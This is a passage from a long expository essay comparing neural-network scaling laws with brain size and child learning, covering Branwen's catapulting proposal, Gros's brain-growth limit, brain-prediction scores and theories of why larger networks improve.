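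Children can also choose what to learn, by exploring and asking questions. In theory this could enormously reduce the amount of data they need, since each well-chosen question can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Branwen doubts that children choose so well. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and Branwen once spent weeks making a video-game character jump into the same pit because the sound was funny. Some repetition is useful, at least for networks, which learn almost as much from up to four passes through a text as from the same amount of new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that the benefit falls quickly after that, and Qin and colleagues found that extra passes help large networks less than small ones.

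Adults may improve the data children learn from by speaking to them simply, but the evidence from networks is weak here too. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar. In a German experiment, models learned syntax better from complex sentences and vocabulary better from fragments. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither conversations nor rewards modelled on child development were enough to make a small model communicate well. However, these models imitate only part of a child's situation, since a child can also point at a dog, ask what it is and see it run away.

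Inherited structure is a more promising explanation, because a learner with little data depends heavily on its starting assumptions. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a language model gets only as much text as a child, its design and training method largely determine the result. Cannell objects that the genome is far too small to describe the brain's connections, since it holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of what he estimates the synapses hold. He adds that a learner with enough data can overcome its starting assumptions. But children don't have that much data, and a few genetic instructions about what to attend to or when to learn could make a large difference without specifying any connection.

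Branwen asks why humans take thousands of hours to learn to crawl if evolution supplied so much useful knowledge. One experiment also suggests that an animal's visual system may not need much knowledge from evolution. In 2023 Lalit Pandey and colleagues raised newborn chicks in a controlled virtual world and trained general-purpose vision networks on simulated recordings of what the chicks would have seen. The networks learned to recognise objects from new angles, as the chicks did. Recognising a few objects is much easier than learning a language, so this result is weak evidence about how children learn grammar.

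The brain might also have a better learning rule. Branwen's main argument against this is that since 1949 researchers have proposed rules that real neurons could follow, and none has clearly beaten backpropagation. That is weak evidence, because most machine-learning research has tried to save compute, not data. When Kim and colleagues tried to save data, they made quick progress. By combining many large networks trained separately on the same text, they could match the best loss their standard method would reach with 5.17 times as much data. In 2026 other researchers used related methods on 100 million tokens and estimated a saving of about 13-fold. These savings are far short of 14,000-fold, but they show that the usual way of training networks wastes a lot of data.

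The BabyLM contest tests such ideas. Its organisers want both more efficient training and models similar enough to people that experiments on them can inform research on human learning (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). In the 2025 round, the system that did best on standard language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its designers changed which words they hid as training went on. One of the contest's tests checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one.

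Branwen cites a BabyLM model as evidence that networks can learn well from little data. But the contest gives models easier conditions than children have. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that models may go through the text ten times with unlimited compute, so they can process up to a billion words. Only 39% of the text in the first round resembled what children encounter. Choosing the grammatical sentence is also only a small part of what a child can do with language.

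Comparisons between networks and adults can exaggerate the human advantage, since adults bring years of learning to any new task. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that its ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognizable. People took much longer to finish this version. Large language models likewise learn a new task from a few examples after long training on other text. Earlier learning can explain why an adult masters a game quickly, but it doesn't explain how a child learns so much.

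### Branwen's catapulting proposal

Branwen suggests that people learn well from little data because their brains are so large, provided that the brain also learns in an unusual way. The idea builds on grokking, an effect that Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2021. They trained small networks on simple arithmetic. The networks soon memorised the answers in the training data but got almost every new problem wrong. Long after their training error had reached zero, some began to solve new problems because they had found a general procedure.

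Branwen pictures training as a walk through a landscape in which lower ground means lower loss. Ordinary training leads to the nearest valley, where the network has memorised its data and learned many shortcuts. In a wider valley farther away, it has learned a general procedure. A high learning rate, meaning large changes to the parameters at each step, could "catapult" the network out of the nearest valley, and a very large number of parameters would provide easy paths to the wider one.

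Training a language model this way would involve four steps.

1. Build a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps more than 100 trillion.
2. Train it on about 100 million words, chosen for variety and with duplicates removed so that memorising them helps little.
3. Raise and lower the learning rate repeatedly, and penalise large parameters. The loss should jump each time the rate rises and then fall below its previous best.
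4. Keep going even if the network does badly on standard tests for most of its training.

Branwen thinks this would explain several oddities of human development. Children would develop in spurts because each cycle builds new skills on the last. People would forget most of their early childhood because the brain keeps reusing the connections that held those memories. Sleep might act as the penalty on large parameters, which would fit Giulio Tononi's theory that sleep weakens connections across the whole brain. Savants, whose abstract reasoning is often poor, would be people whose brains stayed in the memorising valley.

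These explanations fit facts that Branwen already knew, so they are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be. The proposal does predict that a catapulted network should know fewer facts than an ordinary one but do better on the hardest problems. It should also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. On hard problems, its loss should fall with a steeper exponent, so it should eventually overtake ordinary networks even if it starts far behind.

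Branwen proposes testing this cheaply with arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, look for a training schedule that improves the scaling exponent on them, and check whether the network has learned real arithmetic. They could also train small image-recognition networks for a long time with a learning rate that rises and falls. Few other theories predict that this would make a small network hard to fool, so success would support this one.

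Branwen rates the whole proposal "unlikely", and nobody seems to have tested it in full. According to the essay, there is essentially no research on repeatedly raising the learning rate in large language models, or on models with more than 10 trillion parameters that are trained in the ordinary way and not split into parts that work separately. Branwen considers the results of Kim and colleagues consistent with the proposal, since they used oversized networks, many passes through a small text and strong weight decay. But two of their results don't match it: the best learning rate was lower for larger networks, and the loss fell smoothly with size towards a floor. The 2026 work with 100 million tokens used a learning rate that rose and fell repeatedly. But it needed less data partly because it combined the different networks this produced, so it doesn't show that a single network jumped to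 a better solution.

If catapulting did work, it would strengthen the scaling argument. A brain with far more synapses than its data seem to justify would not be wasteful, because the extra synapses would let it learn from so little data.

### Gros's limit on brain growth

Claudius Gros, a physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, worries about the opposite problem, that a larger brain might take too long to train. He starts from a rule for the performance P of two fully trained networks, A and B, that differ only in their number of parameters N:

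P_A/(P_A + P_B) ≈ N_A/(N_A + N_B)

If A is twice as large as B, the right-hand side is 2/3, which in a game means that A wins about two times in three. Gros then assumes that the compute needed for training grows as N². If an ordinary human brain needs 15 years of training, one twice as large would need 2² × 15 = 60 years. He adds that networks improve little during most of their training and rapidly near the end. A person with a brain twice as large might therefore do worse than other people for the first 40 or 50 years, which evolution would be unlikely to favour. Gros acknowledges that other limits, such as the energy a brain uses, may have determined its size instead.

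The rule for performance comes from game-playing networks. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained hundreds of small networks to play Connect Four and Pentago against themselves, using the same method as DeepMind's AlphaZero. Playing strength grew with network size N as N^0.88 in one game and N^0.87 in the other, close to the simple proportion in Gros's rule. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63, so compute grows as about N^1.6, not N². Doubling the network would then take three times the compute, and by Gros's reasoning the larger brain would need about 45 years. However, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes games in which larger networks failed to improve.

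A more serious problem is that Gros treats compute as time. A network twice as large needs twice as much arithmetic for each training step, which takes longer on the same computer. But a brain with twice as many synapses can also do twice as much at once, because they all work in parallel. Dividing compute by size gives a training time that grows as N, or 30 years for the doubled brain. If compute grows with the exponent of 1.6 instead, training time grows as N^0.6, or about 23 years.

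The predicted lag is doubtful too. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks consistently outplayed smaller ones that had trained on the same amount of data. If two children have the same experiences, the one with the larger brain should therefore be ahead throughout childhood. Larger networks did need more data before they made the best use of their compute, but that matters for budgeting compute and doesn't affect which child is ahead. Neumann and Gros also noted that DeepMind's game-playing programs improved very little late in training, the reverse of the pattern that Gros describes.

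Differences between children provide a more direct test. By Gros's formula, a child with a brain 10% larger than average would need 18 years instead of 15, and should lag behind other children for most of that time. A 2015 analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues found that larger brains were associated with higher test scores in both children and adults.

Gros also assumes that a brain has its full size from the start. To save computation, *InfiX-V1* (2026) trains a small network until its progress slows, then adds width and layers and continues training. The paper compares this with a brain that grows as a child learns. The comparison fits brain volume better than it fits synapses. People have the most synapses in childhood, when they know the least, and the brain later removes many of them.

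### Long childhoods

Animals with large brains tend to grow up slowly. Branwen mentions primates, whales, elephants and birds, groups in which intelligence goes with a long childhood, a long life and few offspring. This is puzzling if larger networks learn more from each example, since a large brain should then need less experience to reach a given level. Branwen's answer is that catapulting requires a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before, so extra brain tissue can't speed it up. Extra food can't speed it up either. Better nutrition has brought puberty forward but doesn't seem to have made children's minds mature much sooner.

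Gros's formula also predicts long childhoods, but it makes them lengthen far too quickly with brain size. If training time grew as the square of brain size and humans needed 15 years, chimpanzees, whose brains are a third the size of human brains, would grow up in less than two years, but they take more than ten. Starting from Cannell's figures for a cat, the formula gives humans a childhood of over 18,000 years. Training time that grows as N^0.6 fits humans better, giving them about 15 years based on the cat's eight months. It fails for the raven, which has less than twice as many synapses as a cat in Cannell's table but takes over four times as long to mature. It also fails for the pilot whale, which has many neurons but matures early.

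Large brains may go with long childhoods for reasons other than the time it takes to train them. A large brain takes time to grow, and parents who can feed their young for years can support both slow growth and a brain that needs a lot of energy. How much the young have to learn from others may also matter, since a human child has far more to learn this way than a young chimpanzee. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing species that have similar brains but whose young have very different amounts to learn from adults.

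## Whether larger networks become better models of the brain

People learn from far less data than networks do, but the two could still process images and words in similar ways. If scale is the common route to intelligence, a network's internal activity should resemble a brain's more closely as the network grows. Researchers have tested this by measuring how well networks of different sizes predict brain recordings from monkeys and people. Larger networks predict them better up to a point, after which extra size and training bring little or no improvement.

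### Scoring a network against a brain

The usual test works as follows.

1. Researchers show pictures to an animal or person, or play them recorded speech, and record the brain's responses.
2. They give the same pictures or words to a trained network and record the activity of the units in each layer.
3. Using most of the stimuli, they fit a linear mapping, which predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the units' activity.
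4. They use the mapping to predict responses to the remaining stimuli and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest possible correlation, called the noise ceiling, and often divide the model's score by it. They usually train the network on pictures, text or sound, and use the brain recordings only to fit the mapping.

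A high score means that a weighted sum of the network's internal activity can predict the brain's responses. It doesn't mean that the network computes anything the way the brain does. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* compared 224 vision networks and found that networks with very different designs and training goals had nearly equal scores. Many of the high-scoring networks clearly differed from one another in their internal activity, so the standard methods of linking networks to brains may be too flexible.

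A network can also score well for irrelevant reasons. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, gave language models the transcript of a story from its beginning, which indirectly revealed how long the scanner had been running. Some brain signals drift during the first minute of a scan, and the mapping could use the elapsed time to predict that drift. This inflated scores by up to 20%, so the team ignored the first 100 seconds of each test story.

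Even a real similarity between language models and brains may come from the stimuli. The review *Linguistics and human brain* points out that both could be sensitive to the same statistical patterns in language without sharing a mechanism.

### Monkeys looking at pictures

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 vision networks from scratch so they could vary network size and the number of training images separately. Most of the networks learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, or from EcoSet, a similar collection.

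The team compared the networks with recordings from four areas of the macaque visual system. These run from V1, which responds to simple features such as edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. A separate behavioural score measured whether the networks confused the same objects that primates do. The two kinds of score followed different curves:

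Neural score = 0.48 − 0.55C^−0.16

Behavioural score = 1 − 1.4C^−0.06

where C is training compute in units of 10^13 operations. The table shows what the formulas give for different amounts of compute.

| Training compute (operations) | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10^20 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 6 × 10^23 (as much as Chinchilla) | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 10^32 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

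The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the networks that the team trained. Still, the neural score has almost stopped rising by 10^20 operations. Noisy recordings can't fully explain this, because the team had already adjusted the scores for noise. The behavioural curve has no plateau below a perfect score, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute.

Adding training images helped more than adding parameters. For the best average score across the brain areas and behaviour, a developer with ten times the compute should use about five times as many images and a network only twice as large. The content of the images also mattered. Networks trained only on photographs of places scored below the general trend, and training on handwritten digits hardly changed the scores.

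A network's design mattered most when training images were scarce. Some convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, matched the neural recordings fairly well before any training. Networks with less built-in structure needed many more images to catch up, but with enough training most designs reached similar scores. Scale improved predictions more for IT than for V1, where small networks with little training did about as well as large ones.

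### People listening to stories

Antonello and colleagues asked a similar question about language. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The team used language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters to predict these signals. They also used speech models, which process sound instead of text.

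| What increased tenfold | Change in the average score |
|---|---|
| Parameters in the language model | +4.4% |
| Parameters in the speech model | +32% |
| Brain recordings used with a language model | +122% |
| Brain recordings used with a speech model | +144% |

The speech models seem to benefit more from size partly because the smallest had only 8 million parameters and scored poorly. The amount of brain recordings affected scores far more than the number of parameters, but more recordings only help researchers fit a better mapping from the same network to the brain. They don't make the network more like a brain. Scores from studies that used different amounts of brain data are therefore hard to compare.

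The language models stopped improving at about 30 billion parameters, which the team again attributes to the mapping. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the mapping used each unit's activity at four different delays. The model with 30 billion parameters had 7,168 units in each layer and therefore needed 28,672 weights, while the model with 66 billion had 9,216 units and needed 36,864. Each person's recordings had only about 33,000 time points, too few to determine that many weights reliably. The larger models may have been at least as similar to the brain without the test showing it.

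Training data probably mattered here too. The best LLaMA model scored about 5% higher than the best model from OPT, the family used for the size comparison. The two models were similar in size, but the LLaMA model had trained on nearly eight times as much text. The families also differed in other ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between vision networks.

Increasing model size improved predictions of brain activity more in some areas than in others. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) found some of the largest gains in the left angular gyrus, an area involved in understanding meaning. As the models grew, they also came to predict activity in the left hemisphere better than in the right. Because language depends more on the left hemisphere in most people, this pattern is stronger evidence than a general rise in scores that larger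 networks are better models of the brain.

### Eight sets of recordings

A plateau in one set of recordings could come from flaws in that set. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) therefore tested vision networks on eight datasets. Three came from electrodes in monkeys' brains, two from fMRI scans of people, and three from EEG and MEG, which measure the brain's electrical and magnetic activity from outside the head.

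Scores levelled off in every dataset as networks grew and trained on more images. Networks from other developers, trained on as many as 2.2 billion images, followed the curves the team fitted to its own smaller networks. Adding parameters again helped less than adding training images, and the benefit ran out sooner.

The team also compared networks with brains without fitting a mapping. They checked whether pairs of pictures that produced similar activity in the network also did so in the brain. The trends were weaker but in the same direction. The plateau in vision is therefore unlikely to be only a side effect of the mapping, though the plateau in the largest language models may be.

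More brain data still raised the scores. In four datasets, the fitted curves approached a perfect score as the number of recorded responses increased, though only when extrapolated well beyond the data. The plateau at 0.48 therefore means that a larger network has almost no advantage over a smaller one when the recordings and the kind of mapping stay the same, not that a network contains only about half of what it needs to predict the brain.

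Gokce and colleagues then trained some networks on brain recordings as well as photographs. One network's average score as a model of the brain rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at classifying photographs fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks also became slightly better models of the brain and slightly worse at classifying photographs.

### Have better networks become worse models?

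Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, use three comparisons to argue that, in some cases, networks are now becoming less similar to the brain as they improve. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, had already argued that networks often match human accuracy using different strategies from people, and that this problem was getting worse with scale.

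- On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks as models of the brain, scores for IT rose with accuracy on ImageNet until networks reached about 70%. Beyond that, the best scores declined.
- The team tested hundreds of networks on newer recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of each picture. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classified photographs more accurately than people, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.
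- People marked the parts of pictures that they found useful for recognising objects, and the team compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The closest match was a moderately accurate network trained to resist adversarial examples. More accurate networks relied more on other clues, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

This evidence is more directly about accuracy than size. Among the more accurate networks, neither the number of parameters nor any other feature the team examined explained which ones predicted IT better. The decline on Brain-Score is also a trend in the best networks at each level of accuracy, so it depends partly on which networks people submitted.

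Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but other studies give reasons to doubt a general reversal. Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate ones still predicted the brain better, with correlations of 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet. This doesn't refute Linsley and colleagues, because the overall correlation could be positive even if prediction gets worse above 70% accuracy. The measures also differ, since Gokce and colleagues averaged over many brain areas, whereas Linsley and colleagues reported a decline for IT. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also reports that better-performing vision models tended to match human fMRI recordings more closely.

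The answer also depends on how researchers measure similarity to the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* lists studies that variously found that similarity rises with scale and then plateaus, that scale has no significant effect, and that more complex networks are less similar to the brain. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) checked whether a network's layers match brain areas in order, with early layers matching early visual areas. Many networks lost this order as they got larger, but CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, gained it.

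The behavioural results are compatible, because a network may confuse the same objects as a person while relying on different parts of the picture. Linsley and colleagues accept that networks' errors have become more human-like. They also found that training networks to rely on the same parts of pictures as people made them better at predicting IT, so the decline is not an unavoidable result of using neural networks. Overall, there is strong evidence for a plateau in vision, but only certain networks and measures show a decline.

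### What the plateau means for a shared cause

The rise in scores at small scales is some evidence that networks and brains improve with size for the same reason. Networks that had never trained on brain data became better at predicting brain activity, especially in the later visual areas, as they became better at recognising objects. But adding training images raised scores more than adding parameters did, while the scaling argument about apes and humans depends mainly on brain size.

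The plateau is evidence against the stronger idea that scale leads networks and brains to the same solution. Vision networks kept getting more accurate after they had almost stopped becoming more like the brain, so their later gains must have come from something else.

Even if brain-prediction scores level off as networks grow, the weaker claim that size helps brains and networks for the same reason could still be true. The Master Synthesis proposes that larger systems do better because they search over more programs. If so, two systems could both benefit from size and still find different programs, particularly if one trains on labelled photographs and the other grows up in a moving body. But the scores would then provide little evidence for or against the weaker claim.

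More recordings of the same kind are unlikely to settle this. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) warns that larger vision models may predict neural responses better even as the way they compute becomes less like the brain's, and calls for stricter tests, including causal ones. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) suggests studying AI models as biologists study laboratory animals, by altering them and observing what changes.

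Researchers could also study brains of different sizes. The scaling studies compare networks of many sizes with recordings from macaques or adult humans, and none examines whether brains change with size as networks do. If size has the same effect on both, the differences between a small network and a large one should resemble the differences between a marmoset's brain and a human's. To test this, researchers would need to show several primate species the same pictures and record their responses by the same method.

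## Why more units help, and whether the reason holds for brains

The shared-cause claim holds that networks and brains improve with size for the same reason. Machine-learning researchers have three main theories of why a network's loss follows a power law, but they have not agreed on one. The theories also suggest different answers to the simpler question of why extra neurons should help a person solve a short puzzle.

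### A puzzle solved in a minute

Scott Alexander raised this question on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A person taking an IQ test may have a minute or less to find the rule behind a set of shapes. Alexander asks how having 150 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would help. Extra neurons might store more facts, but the puzzle requires hardly any. (If neuron number varies as brain volume does, this gap is about four standard deviations, so few pairs of people differ by so much.)

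He considers four answers.

- A larger brain has a larger region for matching patterns. This only moves the question, because someone must then explain why a larger region works better.
- A larger brain stores more old patterns to compare with the new one. But people who practise on thousands of these puzzles improve only a little, and a genius who has seen far fewer still beats them.
- A larger brain absorbs deep patterns from everything it meets, even *Paradise Lost*, and these help with unrelated problems. Alexander doubts that poetry and maths puzzles have that much in common.
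- People have more concepts to store than neurons, so each neuron has to serve several concepts. With more neurons the concepts interfere less, and the person can search more accurately for a solution before losing track of the problem.

Alexander prefers the last answer. A friend he quotes adds that a larger brain or network has many more ways to represent any rule, so it is more likely to find one of them while learning.

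### Approximating a surface more finely

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but a few things, such as angle, lighting and expression, account for most of the differences between such photographs. The photographs therefore lie on a kind of surface inside the larger space of possible images. The number of independent directions on that surface is its intrinsic dimension, d.

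In this theory, a network divides the surface into small regions and uses a simple approximation in each. The exponent follows in four steps.

1. Cut the surface into cubes with sides of length s. This takes s^−d cubes, and the number of cubes is proportional to the number of parameters, N.
2. Approximate the right answer within each cube by a linear function. If the answer changes smoothly, the error is proportional to s².
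3. Loss grows as the square of this error, so it is proportional to s^4.
4. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

If d = 8, the exponent is 0.5. Halving the side of every cube takes 2^8, or 256, times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models implies a d of about 53. Halving the sides would then take 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15, times as many parameters. This would explain why the power law continues over a wide range of sizes, since even a very large increase in parameters shrinks the cubes only slightly.

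The theory did well on simple tasks. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks whose output depended on between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring patterns of activity, and their estimates closely matched 4 divided by the exponent. The theory also fitted a simple image classifier. But for the language model GPT-2, they measured a dimension of at least 90, not the 53 implied by its exponent. The theory only requires the exponent to be at least 4/d, so this result doesn't contradict it, but doesn't support it much either. The method for estimating d is also unreliable above about 20.

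Even the 4 in 4/d is uncertain. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives an exponent of 2/d and treats the dimensions it implies as order-of-magnitude estimates. With the exponent of 0.34 from the Hoffmann formula, 4/d gives language about 12 dimensions and 2/d gives it about 6.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the theory to the amount of training data. It also reports that merging a task's categories into broader ones did not change the exponent for data, which suggests that networks mostly learn how the data vary rather than the details of one task. Such knowledge would transfer to other tasks, as in Alexander's third answer, though perhaps only to tasks with similar data. The theory does little to explain the puzzle, because a finer approximation helps with close distinctions, and the shapes in an IQ test are usually easy to tell apart.

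### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as adding numbers or recalling a fact. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it. It learns skills in order of how often they are useful, and a larger network learns more of them.

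Suppose that the skill in position k is needed for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). A network with the first n skills still does badly whenever it needs a later one. The loss from missing skills is therefore proportional to the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k greater than n, which is approximately

∫ k^−(α+1) dk from n to infinity = n^−α/α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and this part of the loss is proportional to N^−α. The loss exponent is thus one less than the exponent of the skill frequencies, so frequencies that fall as k^−1.34 would produce the 0.34 in the Hoffmann formula.

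The same list gives an exponent for data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, D examples are enough for a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss exponent is α/(α+1), or 0.25 for α = 0.34. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.28, but the later refit of their data gave 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, which in the model equals the one for data.

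Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that met their assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, and each was to check whether a different set of three digits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly because they learned different subtasks at different sizes. This may be why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models while the loss curve stays smooth.

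The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 predictions by a small language model and grouped those that would have changed the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many others. Most predictions also improved gradually across several model sizes. The team can explain this if most predictions use many skills, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in separate units.

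Frequency alone can't determine the order of learning. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes research in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. So a model might learn a common skill late if that skill depends on a rare one.

This theory resembles Alexander's second answer, except that the brain stores general procedures instead of old examples. That explains why practice on examples might not be enough. It doesn't explain why, when two people have both learned the right procedure, the one with more neurons should use it better. The theory better explains how many kinds of problem a brain can solve than how well it solves any one kind.

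### Storing more concepts than units

Alexander's preferred answer is closest to the theory in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). A network can represent each concept as a direction in a space with one dimension for each unit in a layer. The number of units is the layer's width, m. Two units can represent two concepts at right angles, so that neither affects the other. A third concept forces some directions to overlap, so activating one concept partly activates another. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions.

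When there are far more concepts than dimensions and the network spreads them out well, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m in a layer of m units, or 0.001 for 1,000 units and 0.0005 for 2,000. The loss from interference depends on the squared overlap, so it also falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues found this result in small artificial networks for many patterns of concept frequency, provided the frequencies did not fall too steeply from common concepts to rare ones. When they made the networks store only the common concepts, the loss depended on the frequencies, much as it does with a list of skills.

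They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depended on size fell as m^−0.91, close to the prediction. But Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that this analysis treats every token as a concept and looks only at the output layer. Something other than interference might limit the rest of the network.

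Superposition could plausibly explain why the extra neurons help with a puzzle, because interference matters most when many concepts are active together. Someone solving the puzzle has to keep several shapes, positions and possible rules in mind. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that reading any combination of k active concepts by simple weighted sums requires a width that grows nearly as k². By that rule, a brain with 1.5 times the width could handle about 1.2 times as many concepts at once, and one with three times the width about 1.7 times as many. Even a gain that small could be enough for a person to hold the whole puzzle in mind. However, the proof concerns the worst case, and a more elaborate way of reading the concepts needs a width roughly proportional to k.

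We don't know whether brains use superposition. Neurons that respond to several things are not enough evidence, because concepts at right angles can each involve many of the same neurons. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 that neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of task features. This mixing seems to make combinations easier to tell apart, and Shi and colleagues warn against equating it with storing more concepts than there are dimensions.

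### Power laws from random walks

Many theories, including the one about skills, trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Word frequencies, for example, follow a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the data is necessary by using artificial data without one. They made a random graph of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links and produced sequences by repeatedly moving from one point to a randomly chosen neighbour. No point was much more common than the others, and each step depended only on the current point.

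Small language models trained to predict the next point still followed power laws. The exponent was about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and a power law fitted much better than an exponential curve. A scaling law therefore doesn't require power-law frequencies. The surface theory also seems not to apply, because a sequence of arbitrary labels has no obvious underlying smooth surface. Either theory could still be right about ordinary text or images, but neither can be the only explanation for why networks follow power laws.

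The exponent for parameters still depended on the data. It was about twice as high on the team's simplest artificial text as on natural text, and in between, at 0.55, on text generated by a one-layer network.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest looking for the cause in the learning process. When networks of different sizes go through the same data once, they take the same number of training steps, but the larger ones reach a lower loss. Extra parameters may make good solutions easier to find, which is close to what Alexander's friend proposed and to the search over programs in the Master Synthesis. Small networks may often be able to represent a better solution than the one they learn. If so, using the best possible training method for each size might remove the power law for parameters. A law that depends on the weaknesses of one learning method need not hold for brains, which may have different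 weaknesses.

### Fixed exponents and varying coefficients

Liu and Gore, who argue that current language models share the same exponents, give a separate cause for each part of the loss.

- Loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. This comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, which makes progress slower as predictions become more confident.
- Loss falls as 1/width because of superposition.
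- Loss falls as 1/depth because many layers do similar work, so their errors average out.

At the best ratio of width to depth, the last two together give the exponent of one third for parameters. Data and design would change only the constants that multiply each term.

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, reach the opposite conclusion using a simpler mathematical model of learning, in which more redundant data give a smaller exponent. Liu and Gore suggest that each kind of theory could be right at a different stage of training. Cagnetta and colleagues' method predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, which agrees with early training. Later, when the model's predictions become confident, the exponent is closer to one third.

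Fixed exponents would give the scaling argument only limited support, because the coefficients also matter. With an exponent of one third, a better design that lowered the coefficient by 31% would help as much as tripling the number of parameters. Researchers would need to know the coefficients for two species to calculate how much of the difference between them comes from size. The causes are also partly specific to language models, since nobody has shown that a brain contains anything equivalent to a softmax output or a deep stack of similar layers.

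### Does a brain meet the assumptions?

The three theories rely on much the same assumptions about the learner.

| Assumption | Data surface | List of skills | Superposition | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Gradient descent | No, but needs a nearly optimal fit | No, but must learn common skills first | No, but must spread concepts out well | Unknown |
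| Independent samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed architecture | Yes | Yes, with equal space for each skill | Yes, except for width | Only roughly |

A learner with a fixed objective adjusts to reduce the same loss throughout training. Nobody has identified a single quantity that a whole brain reduces, and an animal's goals change with hunger, danger and age. Parts of the brain may come closer to having a fixed objective. If the visual cortex learns by predicting what the eyes will see next, a theory that assumes a fixed objective could hold for vision but not for intelligence in general.

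The surface theory assumes only that a network fits its data nearly as well as its size allows. The network could reach that fit by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, or by any other method. The explanation based on easier learning depends much more on the method.

Animals don't learn from independent samples, since each moment resembles the one before. This may not be a serious problem. Bi and Calhoun calculate that dependence between samples slows learning without changing the exponent, if it fades quickly enough. In their simulations, strongly correlated data gave larger errors but curves with similar slopes. A greater difficulty is that animals' choices change what they learn from. For this reason, Sharma and Kaplan say it is unclear how their theory would apply to learning by reward.

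Doubling the width of an ordinary network roughly quadruples its connections, because each unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. A neuron in a large brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so the number of synapses grows more nearly in proportion to the number of neurons. A theory based on parameters and a theory based on width can therefore predict very different gains from the same increase in brain size. The table shows how much the part of the loss that each theory explains would fall if parameters and width each grew in proportion to neurons.

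| Theory | Exponent | 1.5 times the neurons | 3 times the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data surface with 53 dimensions | 0.075 | 3% | 8% |
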